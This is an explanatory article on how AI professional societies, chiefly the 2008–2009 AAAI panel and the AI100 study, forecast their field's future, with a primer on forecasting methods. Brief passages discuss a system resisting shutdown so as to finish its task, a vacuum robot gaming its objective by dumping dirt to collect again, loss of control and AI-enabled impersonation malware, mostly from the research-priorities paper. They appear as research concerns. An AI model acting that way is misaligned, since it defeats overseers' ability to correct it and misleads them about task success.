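# How professional AI societies forecast the long-range development of their field

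## The societies, their exercises and the kinds of statement they make

Since 2008, professional societies in computing and artificial intelligence (AI) have organized projects to work out how their field may or should develop over the coming years and decades. These exercises include invited panels, research workshops, surveys, lists of technology predictions that their authors later grade, and a study planned to last a century. A separate body of work comes from safety-focused forecasters, the groups and individuals who forecast AI mainly to judge its severe risks. They rely on probabilities, measured trends, models and scenarios.

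### The organizations

A professional society is a membership body of researchers and practitioners. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a US nonprofit, is the main international society of AI researchers. It runs one of the field's large conferences and publishes *AI Magazine*. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947, covers all of computing. It has a special-interest group for AI and runs a conference on AI, ethics and society with AAAI. The IEEE Computer Society, the computing branch of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, publishes technology predictions.

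The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) is the arm of the Computing Research Association (CRA) that organizes long-range research agendas in the United States. CRA's members are university departments, laboratories and professional societies, including AAAI, ACM and the IEEE Computer Society.

CRA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, which grew out of a joint effort by CCC and AAAI in 2018 and 2019, describes both bodies. AAAI then had over 4,000 members and more than 200 elected fellows, and its aims included guiding research planners and funders as well as advancing the science. CCC's mission was to formulate research visions and explain their importance to policymakers, industry and the public. Both bodies therefore work partly to persuade. This does not make their statements about the future unreliable, but a body that seeks support for research has reason to describe the future in terms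 of what research could achieve, so readers can expect it to state goals more often than probability estimates.

Stanford University hosts the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which commissions a report every five years. By its own account, AI100 grew out of the panel on long-term AI futures that AAAI convened in 2008. The panel's questions proved too large for a single study, so Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired it, proposed a century-long program, which Stanford accepted in 2014. Sheila McIlraith, who was a member of the AAAI panel, now chairs the standing committee that oversees AI100 and frames its questions.

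### Two forerunners from the 1990s

AAAI had looked ahead before 2008, over a shorter period and for a government reader. In April 1994 it held a meeting to help ARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency (now DARPA), define an agenda for foundational AI research. According to the abstract of *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems*, AAAI first asked its fellows and officers to recommend areas where a major research effort could bring large scientific gains, and benefits for defense, over the next ten years. Participants then debated the suggestions in light of national needs. Grosz and Davis (1994), then AAAI's president and president-elect, edited the report. It has chapters on four types of application (intelligent simulation, specialist systems for finding information, "intelligent project coaches" and teams of robots) and on research areas such as learning,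 perception and collaboration.

A second report, in 1995, addressed the National Information Infrastructure, the Clinton administration's program for nationwide computer networks. It came out of a workshop whose attendees had received the ARPA report beforehand. According to AAAI's *AI Science Policy* page, the report argued that AI techniques could play a central part in making the infrastructure useful and usable because they offered the best way to meet three key challenges.

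Both reports advised government on research, so readers looking for a picture of AI in 2005 will find priorities instead. Readers also look to later, better-known documents for things those documents were not meant to provide.

### Four kinds of statement about the future

Take machine interpreting in courtrooms as a subject; the examples that follow are invented.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen and how probable it is: "There is a 70% chance that by the end of 2032 a court in the European Union will hold a criminal trial in which software alone interprets for the defendant." A scenario is a description of what could happen: "Courts buy an interpreting system to clear a backlog, human interpreters leave the profession, and a fault then goes unnoticed for months." A roadmap goal is something people should achieve: "By 2035 interpreting systems should cover 300 languages, which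 will require a public archive of recorded speech." A reassurance or warning is advice on what to worry about: "Defendants have more to fear from long delays than from mistranslation."

Readers often take scenarios, goals and warnings for forecasts. The mistake matters because each kind of statement has its own way of being wrong.

The fair way to test a 70% forecast is to collect many forecasts at that level from the same person and see whether about seven in ten came true, since one miss does not refute it. Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less probable. If a scenario has four steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the steps before it, the whole has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. With ten such steps, the chance falls to about 11%. An author can still have good reason to publish a scenario that they think will probably not happen,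 for instance to show readers where a plan would break down.

Whether a goal is met depends partly on effort. If the archive of recorded speech never gets its money, the 300 languages may not arrive by 2035, and we would learn nothing about the foresight of the people who set the target. Participants in the 2019 roadmap set milestones for 5, 10 and 15 years on the way to 20-year "stretch goals", which are by design goals that they may miss. Whether a warning is justified depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. A 5% chance of a disaster can justify a strong warning, even though the disaster probably won't occur. People may also heed the warning and prevent the harm, which can make the warning look mistaken.

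The societies' documents mix these kinds of statement. In 2008, AAAI asked its panel to predict outcomes, consider actions to take in advance, and judge which anxieties about AI were myths and which were potential realities. The 2019 roadmap consists mainly of goals, but its introduction also forecasts, without giving a probability, that AI systems will still be far from having general intelligence after twenty years.

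### Definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Authors differ over which tasks count, whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, and whether to include physical work, so a date for AGI means little until its author has settled these points. AAAI's 2008 charge doesn't use the term and refers instead to "human-level" abilities along a variety of dimensions, which allows for a system far above people on some dimensions and below them on others. The 2019 roadmap called the term "AI" a moving target too, since people may stop counting today's AI as AI once more sophisticated programs exist.

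An intelligence explosion is a hypothesized rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving their successors. AAAI's charge credits the idea to the statistician I. J. Good. A system good enough at AI research designs a better one, which is also a better researcher and so completes the next design sooner. Whether this loop produces an explosion depends on how the time per round changes. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which stays under four years however many rounds there are. If each redesign is harder than the last and takes as long or longer, progress is only ordinary. Much of the disagreement about the hypothesis is over which case is closer to the truth, and whether shortages of computing power or slow experiments would interrupt the loop.

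The title of the latest AI100 report refers to a "scaling era". Scaling means improving AI systems by using more computing power and more data, which is essentially the definition Smith (2026) gives when summarizing the report in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

The median year is the year by which a forecaster, or the middle member of a group, gives an event a 50% chance. Suppose five people give 2029, 2032, 2035, 2060 and 2100 as their median years. The group's median is 2035, but the average is 2051 because the two late answers pull it up, so survey organizers usually prefer the median. The median doesn't show the spread, however, and the answers 2034, 2035, 2035, 2035 and 2036 would have the same one. Someone who gives 2035 as their median year thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then, which is different from predicting that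 it will happen in 2035. They may also think there is a 20% chance that it never happens.

Resolution criteria are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. The courtroom forecast above needs several. The forecaster has to specify whether a pretrial hearing counts as part of a trial, whether software counts as working alone if a human interpreter sits silently in the room, and whose record of the trial will be used to judge the forecast. Such criteria make it possible to show that a forecast was wrong, whereas a forecaster who writes only that AI "will transform the courts within a decade" can claim success under almost any outcome.

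### How a group arrives at one view

Most look-ahead exercises present the view of a group, and the way the group forms that view affects the result.

In open discussion, a chair brings people together to argue, a few of them write a draft, and the others comment until everyone can accept it. The great advantage is that members can tell each other what they know. But the first confident estimate tends to influence later ones, junior members hesitate to contradict eminent ones, and groups spend more time on what everyone already knows than on what only one member knows. Drafting can also hide disagreement. Members who expect a breakthrough within ten years and members who expect none in their lifetimes can all sign the sentence "considerable uncertainty remains", so readers won't learn that the panel was split.

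Independent polling avoids most of this. An organizer puts the same questions to each person separately and then reports the median or the average. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a current example, in which experts answer forecasting questions in monthly surveys. The case for polling is statistical: if people err independently, their errors partly cancel. Let σ (sigma) stand for the typical size of one person's error, n for the number of people, and ρ (rho) for the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The typical error of the average is then

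σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If respondents' errors are unrelated, 25 respondents reduce the typical error to a fifth of σ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 25 respondents reduce it only to about 0.57σ, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.55σ. Researchers who trained in the same departments and read the same papers are likely to share some errors, so a large sample from one profession reduces error less than its size suggests. Poll results also depend on who replies and how the questions are worded, and a respondent with a decisive argument has no way to pass it on.

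The Delphi method is meant to let people exchange arguments without social pressure. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed it in the 1950s and 1960s. A facilitator sends out a questionnaire, collects anonymous answers and returns a summary to everyone. The summary typically gives the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the reasons offered by people with extreme answers. Participants may then revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop moving much, often after two to four rounds. Anonymity protects a junior member who disagrees with a famous one, but people who see that they are far from the median may still move toward it without having heard a good reason. Dissenters may also lose patience and drop out. In either case, the range narrows and the group looks more certain, though it has learned nothing. The facilitator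 also has considerable power, because he or she decides which arguments the participants read.

Combinations are common. AAAI's procedure of 1994 already joined two of these methods, with a written request for suggestions first and a debate afterwards.

### The exercises from 2008 to 2026

Invited groups carried out most of the exercises on record. AI100 convenes study panels of invited experts, who deliberate and write a joint report. Since the second report, each panel has answered a set of standing questions so that readers can compare the answers over time. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021) counts 12 standing questions in that edition, plus two questions that came from workshops. The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues, 2021), has 17 authors. The third appeared on November 10,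 2026. Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) gives its panel as 12 people, and *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), from Stanford HAI, the institute that administers AI100, mentions twelve standing questions and two "deep dives". AAAI returned to the panel format for a March 2025 report, which covered 17 topics and was led by Francesca Rossi, the society's outgoing president, according to AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026).

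| Exercise | Organizer | Participants | Horizon | Method | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, 2008–2009 | AAAI | 25 invited researchers, including two co-chairs | Long term, no fixed year | Three focus groups and a meeting at Asilomar, California | Report from the chairs; conference briefing |
| AI100, first report, 2016 | AI100 at Stanford | Invited study panel | To 2030 | Panel deliberation | Joint report |
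| 20-year AI research roadmap, 2018–2019 | CCC with AAAI | 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partners | 20 years | Three workshops, a town hall meeting and public comment | Roadmap with milestones and recommendations |
| AI100, second report, 2021 | AI100 at Stanford | Study panel of 17 | No single end date; next report after five years | Answers to 12 standing questions and two workshop questions | Joint report |
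| Panel on the Future of AI Research, 2025 | AAAI | Invited panel and survey respondents | No single end date | Panel chapters on 17 topics, with a survey | Joint report |
| AI100, third report, 2026 | AI100 at Stanford | Study panel of 12 | No single end date; next report after five years | Answers to 12 standing questions, with two deep dives | Joint report |
| Technology predictions, repeated editions | IEEE Computer Society | Invited technologists | From one year to about a decade | Experts select and rate technologies, then grade earlier predictions | Prediction reports and scorecards |

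The same people appear in several rows. At least seven members of AAAI's first panel are also listed as panel members in AAAI (2025): Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Eric Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Bart Selman, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe. Selman also co-led the 2019 roadmap, and Dietterich co-led one of its three workshops. Michael Wooldridge belonged to the 2025 panel and chaired the AI100 panel of 2026. Barbara Grosz, co-editor of the report to ARPA, was on the panel of 2008–2009. Some overlap is natural, since societies invite senior people and a field has a limited number of them. Returning members also remember what an earlier group got wrong. But the overlap makes agreement between two of these exercises weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups, because the same people may bring the same errors to both.

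## The invited expert panel of 2008–2009

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 as president of AAAI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. He was reacting partly to people outside the profession. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had popularized the idea of a "singularity", a moment when people create machines smarter than themselves and extremely rapid change follows. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had welcomed the prospect in a 2005 book, and in the summer of 2009 the new Singularity University began offering courses on how to prepare for it. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said he had felt that computer scientists would eventually have to make some sort of statement, and he compared the technologists' ideas to the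 Rapture, the belief among some Christians that God will take the faithful up to heaven.

Besides the singularity, AAAI asked the panel to consider the nature and timing of possible AI successes, the fear that people might lose control of computer-based intelligences, and social, economic, legal and ethical effects. It also asked whether guidelines for research, or policies to constrain the behavior of autonomous systems, would be worthwhile.

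### Members and procedure

In AAAI's interim report, Horvitz and Selman described the panel's 25 members as leading AI researchers, well known for their contributions to theory and practice, and gave no other basis for the choice. Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil was a member. Wallach and Allen (2009) noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended. They had a stake in the matter because they had just published a book in that field, but the panel itself recommended that AI researchers engage ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

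Three subgroups divided the work. All three had different names by the time the chairs reported.

| Chair | Name in AAAI's description of the study | Name in the interim report | Main subjects in the interim report |
|---|---|---|---|
| David McAllester | Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines | Pace, Concerns, Control | Intelligence explosion, singularity, loss of control |
| Milind Tambe | Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing | Shorter-Term Challenges | Privacy, cooperation between people and machines, malicious use |
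| David Waltz | Ethical and Legal Challenges | Ethical and Legal Issues | Liability, high-stakes decisions, machines that simulate feelings |

Two of the words that disappeared were "guidelines" and "timing". In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman likewise did not say whether research should have guidelines and gave no timetable for any advance.

Members began talking by phone and email in mid-2008, then met for a weekend at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Campbell (2009) reports in *Smart machines*, an article for *New Scientist*, that they debated and sought consensus there. AAAI dates the meeting to February 21 and 22, 2009, and lists 19 attendees, so about a quarter of the panel seems to have missed it. On July 15 the chairs and six other members gave a one-hour public briefing at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The program entry,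 IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists Tambe and Waltz as speakers but not McAllester, whose subgroup had dealt with the intelligence explosion. The interim report followed in August.

### The findings

The interim report gives no numerical probability or year for any of its statements about the future. The nearest thing to a date is in the opening, where Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI researchers would clearly lead numerous innovations "over the next several decades". The panelists expected great benefits in healthcare, transportation, education, commerce and science. In support, the chairs pointed to the efficiencies that computing had already brought, which few people had imagined twenty years earlier.

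The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about the ideas that had prompted the exercise: an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They did not say how many members were skeptical, how unlikely those members thought the events were, or over what period. McAllester's subgroup nevertheless suggested outreach to reassure people and organizations of "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The outreach would explain why scientists felt comfortable, describe how AI could improve people's lives, and turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

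The same passage of AAAI's interim report contains two requests for more research. Members broadly agreed that researchers should develop better ways to understand and verify how complex computer systems might behave, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted technical work to better define "intelligence explosion" and classify its possible forms, to help people judge how likely and how risky each form was. This second request weakens the finding it accompanies, because the chairs did not say which form the panel had doubted. An explosion could mean that machines go from human level to far beyond it in a week, or that AI research speeds up threefold over a decade, and a person can reasonably think the first very unlikely and the second probable.

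In press coverage that summer, Campbell reported that panel members told the July briefing they unanimously considered human-level AI possible in principle, but that their estimates of when it might arrive ran from 20 to 1,000 years. (Campbell took human-level AI to mean a system capable of expertise across a range of domains, which is looser than many definitions of AGI.) Neither the unanimous view nor the range of dates appears in the interim report. If 20 and 1,000 years are both medians and the chance of success is the same every year, a member who said 20 years gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within two decades, while a member who said 1,000 years gives it about 1.4%. Both could still agree to a sentence expressing skepticism about an intelligence explosion. The member who said 1,000 years thinks the starting point is centuries away, but the one who said 20 would have to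 think that human-level machines would probably not improve themselves very fast.

McAllester, who led the subgroup on control, was something of a dissenter. *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post by a fellow computer scientist, recounts a conversation in which he would not commit to a date but said that computers could outthink people within the next couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. He expected two milestones. The first was easy conversation with computers, which people would notice when automated help systems became helpful. The second was a chain reaction in which a computer turns itself into a better one, which then does the same. He thought machines would need this before they could do everything that people can. His view doesn't strictly contradict the interim report, since something can be possible within twenty years and still be unlikely, but the chairs' text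 doesn't indicate that one of the subgroup leaders thought a singularity was certain eventually.

Tambe's subgroup dealt with more immediate problems. Its members saw value in using AI to protect privacy, in smoother handovers between automated systems and human operators, and in systems that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. They also discussed how criminals or hostile governments might use AI. Future malware might learn about a person over a long period, from many sources, and then do costly and well-hidden damage. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but the panel wanted defensive research to start before there was evidence of an attack. Campbell gives the example members had in mind, a virus that reads the messages, diary and bank details on someone's phone and then impersonates the owner with little help from the thieves. Most of the researchers thought they could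 write such a program, and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University concluded that organized criminals could too. This is the panel's best-argued warning, because the members described a mechanism and could judge from their own skills whether it would work.

The third subgroup mostly produced questions. It asked who is liable if an autonomous system makes an expensive mistake that nobody foresaw, and what happens to people who deal with machines that seem to care about them but don't. The second question was already a practical one for Horvitz, who had recently demonstrated a voice system that asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother said that her child had diarrhea, the face on the screen said it was sorry to hear that. According to The New York Times, a physician later told him that the sympathetic reply was a great idea because "I have no time for that."

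Horvitz and Selman wrote nothing about employment in the interim report, although the terms of reference had called for attention to socioeconomic issues. Attendees told The New York Times that they had discussed self-driving cars, software assistants and service robots as threats to jobs, and they regarded the destruction of a widening range of jobs as a legitimate concern. They also agreed that robots able to kill autonomously either existed already or soon would, but Horvitz and Selman mentioned the targeting of weapons only as an example of a high-stakes decision. Since the report was a summary, an omission doesn't prove that the members thought a subject unimportant.

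### The comparison with 1975

In 1975, more than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers had met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA into sequences that don't occur in nature. Scientists had already halted some experiments because they feared biological hazards. The meeting led to guidelines under which the work could continue, and people have since cited it as a model of how scientists can regulate themselves.

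Horvitz and Selman wanted to borrow some of this reputation, but they acknowledged the limits of the parallel. They wrote in AAAI's interim report that they picked the site primarily because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". Both meetings had the general aim of getting scientists to take responsibility for the social effects of their work, and the chairs hoped to write something as crisp and readable as the biologists' report. Otherwise they saw mainly differences. The biologists had acted urgently, during a moratorium, after a sudden advance, whereas AI had progressed gradually, at a pace its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

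The results differed just as much. The biologists left with rules for their laboratories, while the AI researchers left with topics for study. AI research in 2009 also had no comparable activity to regulate. A biologist could keep a modified bacterium inside a sealed laboratory, but AI was already in use outside the laboratory, in robot vacuum cleaners and in a system that helped lifeguards spot drowning swimmers. Horvitz did tell The New York Times that some AI research might take place in a high-security laboratory, an idea that he and Selman left out of the interim report.

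In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman drew a sharper contrast between recombinant DNA research and AI. He noted that recombinant DNA experiments had posed immediate risks to researchers and the population, and that physical containment did much to address them. He thought AI researchers could agree on something like a ban on autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars need autonomy as much as weapons do. He considered it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behavior or a separate AI module to monitor them.

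Horvitz's panel most resembles the 1975 meeting in its timing. Paul Berg, who organized that meeting and later won a Nobel Prize, told The New York Times that scientists have to engage the public before opposing sides become entrenched, as had happened with genetically modified food. The panel did act early in that sense. But early engagement works only if the public can examine the scientists' reasoning, and the panel published very little of its reasoning on the most contentious question.

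### Criticism and the missing final report

In 2010, readers who took the intelligence explosion seriously objected online that they could find no published rationale for scientists' comfort, although the panel had proposed to share one. The objection is correct about the interim report, in which the chairs recorded a conclusion and a plan to explain it but did not give the explanation.

A reader can still piece together two arguments from other remarks. Campbell reported that most members doubted an intelligence explosion would come in the foreseeable future, because no project of the time seemed likely to lead to systems that could improve themselves. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University added that much AI research aimed at "idiot-savants" that did well only in a narrow range of tasks. These are sensible reasons to doubt an explosion within a few years, but they are a poor guide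 to the following decades, since researchers can start new projects at any time and a narrow system might be good at AI research, the task that matters here.

The other argument is the slow pace of the field. The chairs mentioned it only to explain why they felt less urgency than the biologists had, but it may have influenced the members' skepticism too. Slow progress does suggest that machines are far from being able to do AI research. But it is little evidence about whether an explosion would follow once they could, because Good's feedback loop starts only at that point.

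The chairs' best defense is that they called the document an interim report and a high-level summary of "several findings". Others pointed out in similar online discussions that the critics had never asked the panelists for their reasons, and had spread their own case over long series of blog posts instead of submitting it to journals. This complaint is fair, but it doesn't supply the argument missing from the report.

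The panel very likely never published a final report. In July 2009 The New York Times expected a report from the meeting later that year, and in August the chairs wrote in their interim report that the final one had not yet come out. That sentence was still there when the book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted AAAI's interim report in 2012. In 2026, AAAI's page about the panel still offers only the chairs' 2009 report, the slides from the July briefing and a reference to the newspaper article.

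The 2012 book also printed two replies. Itamar Arel thought the panel's outlook reflected disappointment that no great breakthrough had come. He argued that one might not be far off and suggested that it could come from ideas inspired by neuroscience, such as "deep machine learning". He wanted researchers to assume for the sake of discussion that human-level AI was plausible and ask how long people would be able to steer it, and he warned that dismissing such scenarios could prove a historic mistake. Vinge was friendlier to the panel, agreeing that better collaboration between people and machines mattered and calling it the most important way to secure a good outcome.

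The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to the proposal to reassure the public. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), he argued that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He accepted that people might keep control of them, but worried that the machines would then serve their owners and not everyone. This could bring mass unemployment, dictators with unbeatable robot armies, and a society in which the rich buy better minds and use them to stay rich. The panel had warned about malicious use and privacy, so Hibbard made it sound more complacent than it was. He based his case for early arrival on the claims that the mind has a physical basis and that technology can achieve whatever is physically possible. This reasoning supports the claim that such machines can exist, which the panelists already accepted,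 but not that they will arrive soon. But Hibbard was right that a low chance of losing control would not settle how machines under human control might affect society, and the interim report has little on his main examples.

Horvitz's approach changed somewhat after 2009. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the memo that set out the plan for AI100, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control as a subject for research and asked whether such outcomes were possible and how they might arise. He wrote that people's anxieties need a response even if they are unwarranted. Studies might show that a feared outcome was infeasible or point to ways of making it less likely. The 2009 proposal had been to tell the public that scientists were comfortable, but in 2014 Horvitz treated the reasons for comfort as something researchers still had to find. He still expected delays in putting useful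 AI to work to do more harm than the applications people worried about.

### A change of mood among researchers

In his slides, Selman recalled a general feeling in 2008 and 2009 that developments in AI deserved careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field were alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

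The main reason Selman gave was that machine perception had finally begun to work. For fifty years researchers had developed methods for planning, search and reasoning that relied on information about a system's surroundings, but nothing could supply that information well. His example was Stanley, the car that fellow panel member Sebastian Thrun and his team had built at Stanford, which in 2005 drove more or less "blind". Once computers could recognize what they saw and heard, researchers could combine this ability with many existing methods. Progress that depends on one missing part can look slow for decades and then speed up abruptly once someone supplies it, so the disappointing average pace that the chairs described in 2009 was a poor basis for predicting the next five years.

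Selman also acknowledged that the field had not expected this. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Many researchers had given up on them in the meantime. He also credited the use of data gathered from large numbers of people and commercial investment on a scale new to the field. He still saw large unknowns, especially common sense. If a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", people know at once that "it" means the table, and he was unsure whether machines could learn to do the same.

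Selman offered no survey, so "a good fraction" could mean a fifth of researchers or most of them. His account is still valuable testimony because he co-chaired the panel and had no obvious motive to make it look short-sighted. He also wrote that researchers had reached no consensus on what to do, even though more of them now saw human-level AI approaching.

### The research-priorities paper

The panel's requests for research had more lasting influence than its reassurance. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) called their paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a natural continuation of the panel and similar efforts. Stuart Russell is a co-author of the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, led the Future of Life Institute, which supports research on making AI safe and beneficial.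 They drew on suggestions from a 2015 conference and first published the paper that year in AAAI's *AI Magazine*. The paper was also the basis of an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and David Parkes, all members of the 2008–2009 panel, gave feedback on the draft.

The paper gives technical content to what the panel had requested in a sentence or two. One example is verification, which means proving that a system has some desired property. Such a proof has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system's behavior meets these requirements." Even a correct proof can fail to prevent harm, because the assumptions may be false in the real world or the requirements may be wrong. For instance, an engineer who wants a clean floor might require a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container,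 its best strategy is to dump the dirt on the floor and collect it again, forever.

Systems that improve themselves raise a harder problem, because to stay safe through many rounds of redesign, such a system would have to verify each successor before building it. Gödel's incompleteness theorems, results in mathematical logic about the limits of proof, imply that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot in the obvious way prove that similar systems reason accurately unless it is inconsistent. Russell and colleagues did not know whether researchers could get around this. They also argued, on a point Horvitz and Selman had not discussed, that a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task will tend to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish the task afterwards. They therefore called for work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist when people try to shut them down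 or change their goals.

Russell and colleagues argued that a modest investment in safety research makes sense as long as the probability of human-level AI is non-negligible, whether or not it is near. They compared this to people insuring their homes against fire. They thought few experts could be confident that the probability was negligible, given how such predictions have turned out before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

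The paper quotes the interim report selectively. Russell and colleagues reproduced the panel's skepticism about an intelligence explosion and then, after an ellipsis, its calls for research. They cut the panel's skepticism about a singularity and about large-scale loss of control, the danger their section on control addressed. They also left out the proposal to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. A reader who knew the panel only from this paper would think its members were more worried than they were.

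### What a private discussion can establish

The private discussions at Asilomar affected people who took part. Mitchell told The New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic about AI and convinced that Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who feared the technology, were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to speak out more, especially about the vast amounts of data that companies and others collect about people's lives. Questionnaires rarely change minds this way. Talking in private also lets well-known researchers try out ideas they would hesitate to defend in public. People who know how to build a piece of software are good judges of whether a criminal could build it.

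Nobody on the panel had comparable experience of an intelligence explosion, so outsiders needed to see the members' arguments about one, or at least how their opinions were distributed. The interim report includes neither. It doesn't show whether 13 members were skeptical or 24, or whether they were skeptical before Asilomar or became so there. The chairs could have asked each member, before and after the meeting, for the probability of an explosion by 2030 and by 2100, and printed all 100 answers anonymously on a single page.

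## The study repeated every five years

The AAAI panel of 2008–2009 issued an interim report and disbanded, and nobody was given the job of revisiting its questions. Horvitz designed AI100 to repeat its study every five years for a century, which would produce about twenty reports, of which three have appeared. When experts look ahead only once, they never have to face their errors, and readers never learn whether a second group, knowing more, would have answered differently. Horvitz and his wife, Mary, also endowed the program, so it does not have to persuade funders every few years that AI still deserves study. That could matter a good deal over a century, because enthusiasm and funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s.

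### How an edition comes about

AI100 has a permanent standing committee and a temporary study panel. According to AI100's *People*, the committee's members come from computer science, sociology, ethics, economics and other fields. Membership rotates. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) administers AI100.

The committee first frames the questions, then recruits a study panel, whose members AI100 describes as researchers who build AI systems or study their effects on society. The panelists discuss the questions, draft answers and publish a joint report under their own names. The committee then starts planning the next edition, with a new panel. It can also run workshops between editions. The 2021 panel's two extra questions came from such workshops, one about AI predictions in high-stakes public decisions and the other about using AI to care for people.

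The committee has a lot of influence over the result because panels seldom answer questions they weren't asked. People also move between the two bodies. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first study panel and later the standing committee that framed the questions for the second. This carries experience forward, but it gives outsiders few chances to raise issues the insiders have overlooked.

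AI100 presents its reliance on insiders as a strength. In a text that The Science of Where Magazine reprinted, it stresses that its authors have worked on AI or its social influence as their main profession for many years.

### 2016: a city in 2030

For the first edition, the committee asked how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. Stone and 16 colleagues answered in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in September 2016. The report divides city life into eight domains and, in each, looks back about fifteen years and ahead to the next fifteen.

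| Domain | What the 2016 panel expected by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Transport | Self-driving vehicles become commonplace, and city dwellers own fewer cars and live farther from work |
| Home and service robots | Robots deliver packages and clean offices, but expensive hardware keeps them to narrow jobs |
| Health care | AI helps clinicians diagnose and monitor patients, provided that doctors, nurses and patients trust it |
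| Education | Software tailors lessons to each student, while human teachers remain essential |
| Low-resource communities | Public agencies use predictions to direct limited budgets, if funders make this a priority |
| Public safety and security | Cities rely heavily on AI, for example to analyze camera footage |
| Employment and workplace | AI replaces tasks more than whole jobs in the near term, and creates new kinds of work |
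| Entertainment | Entertainment becomes more interactive and personal |

The panel attached no probabilities to these expectations. Some depend on a condition that could fail even if the panelists understood the technology perfectly. For instance, doctors might distrust a good diagnostic program because of how a hospital introduced it. The table therefore mixes forecasts with goals, as defined earlier.

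Stone's panel also considered whether AI threatened humankind, the subject on which the 2009 report had disappointed its critics. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat, because nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, and nobody was likely to do so in the near future. This improved on the 2009 statement because the word "imminent" limits the claim in time, and later readers can compare the panel's reason with the systems of their own day.

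But the reason rests on the assumption that a machine needs lasting goals of its own to be a serious threat. Software with no goal beyond a short assignment could still do great damage if that helped it finish the assignment.

The panel's advice to government followed from its calm view of the near future. It thought trying to regulate AI in general would be a mistake, because AI has no clear definition and the risks differ so much between domains. It wanted governments to hire people with technical expertise, remove obstacles to research on fairness, security and privacy, and fund studies of AI's social effects.

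Describing a city in 2030 made the report concrete and gave readers a date by which to judge it. But it left little room to discuss war or rivalry between states, and the committee couldn't easily reuse the brief. A panel writing about the same city in 2021 would have been looking nine years ahead instead of fourteen, so readers couldn't have told whether a change of opinion came from new developments or from the shorter forecast period.

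### 2021: the standing questions

For the second edition, the committee wrote questions that any later panel could answer. They cover the most important advances in AI, its open grand challenges, what researchers have learned about human intelligence, and the prospects for more general AI. They also cover public opinion, the duties of governments, the roles of universities and industry, and AI's opportunities, dangers, and effects on social and economic relationships. The committee also asked for pictures that capture recent progress, and asked whether building human ways of thinking into AI systems works well in the long run or whether more general methods win.

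Michael Littman of Brown University chaired the panel. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* described both as "getting real" and said the field had reached a turning point at which people had to pay attention to everyday applications of AI and to how others were abusing the technology. Littman and his colleagues saw progress toward less specialized systems but judged that fully general AI was still far off.

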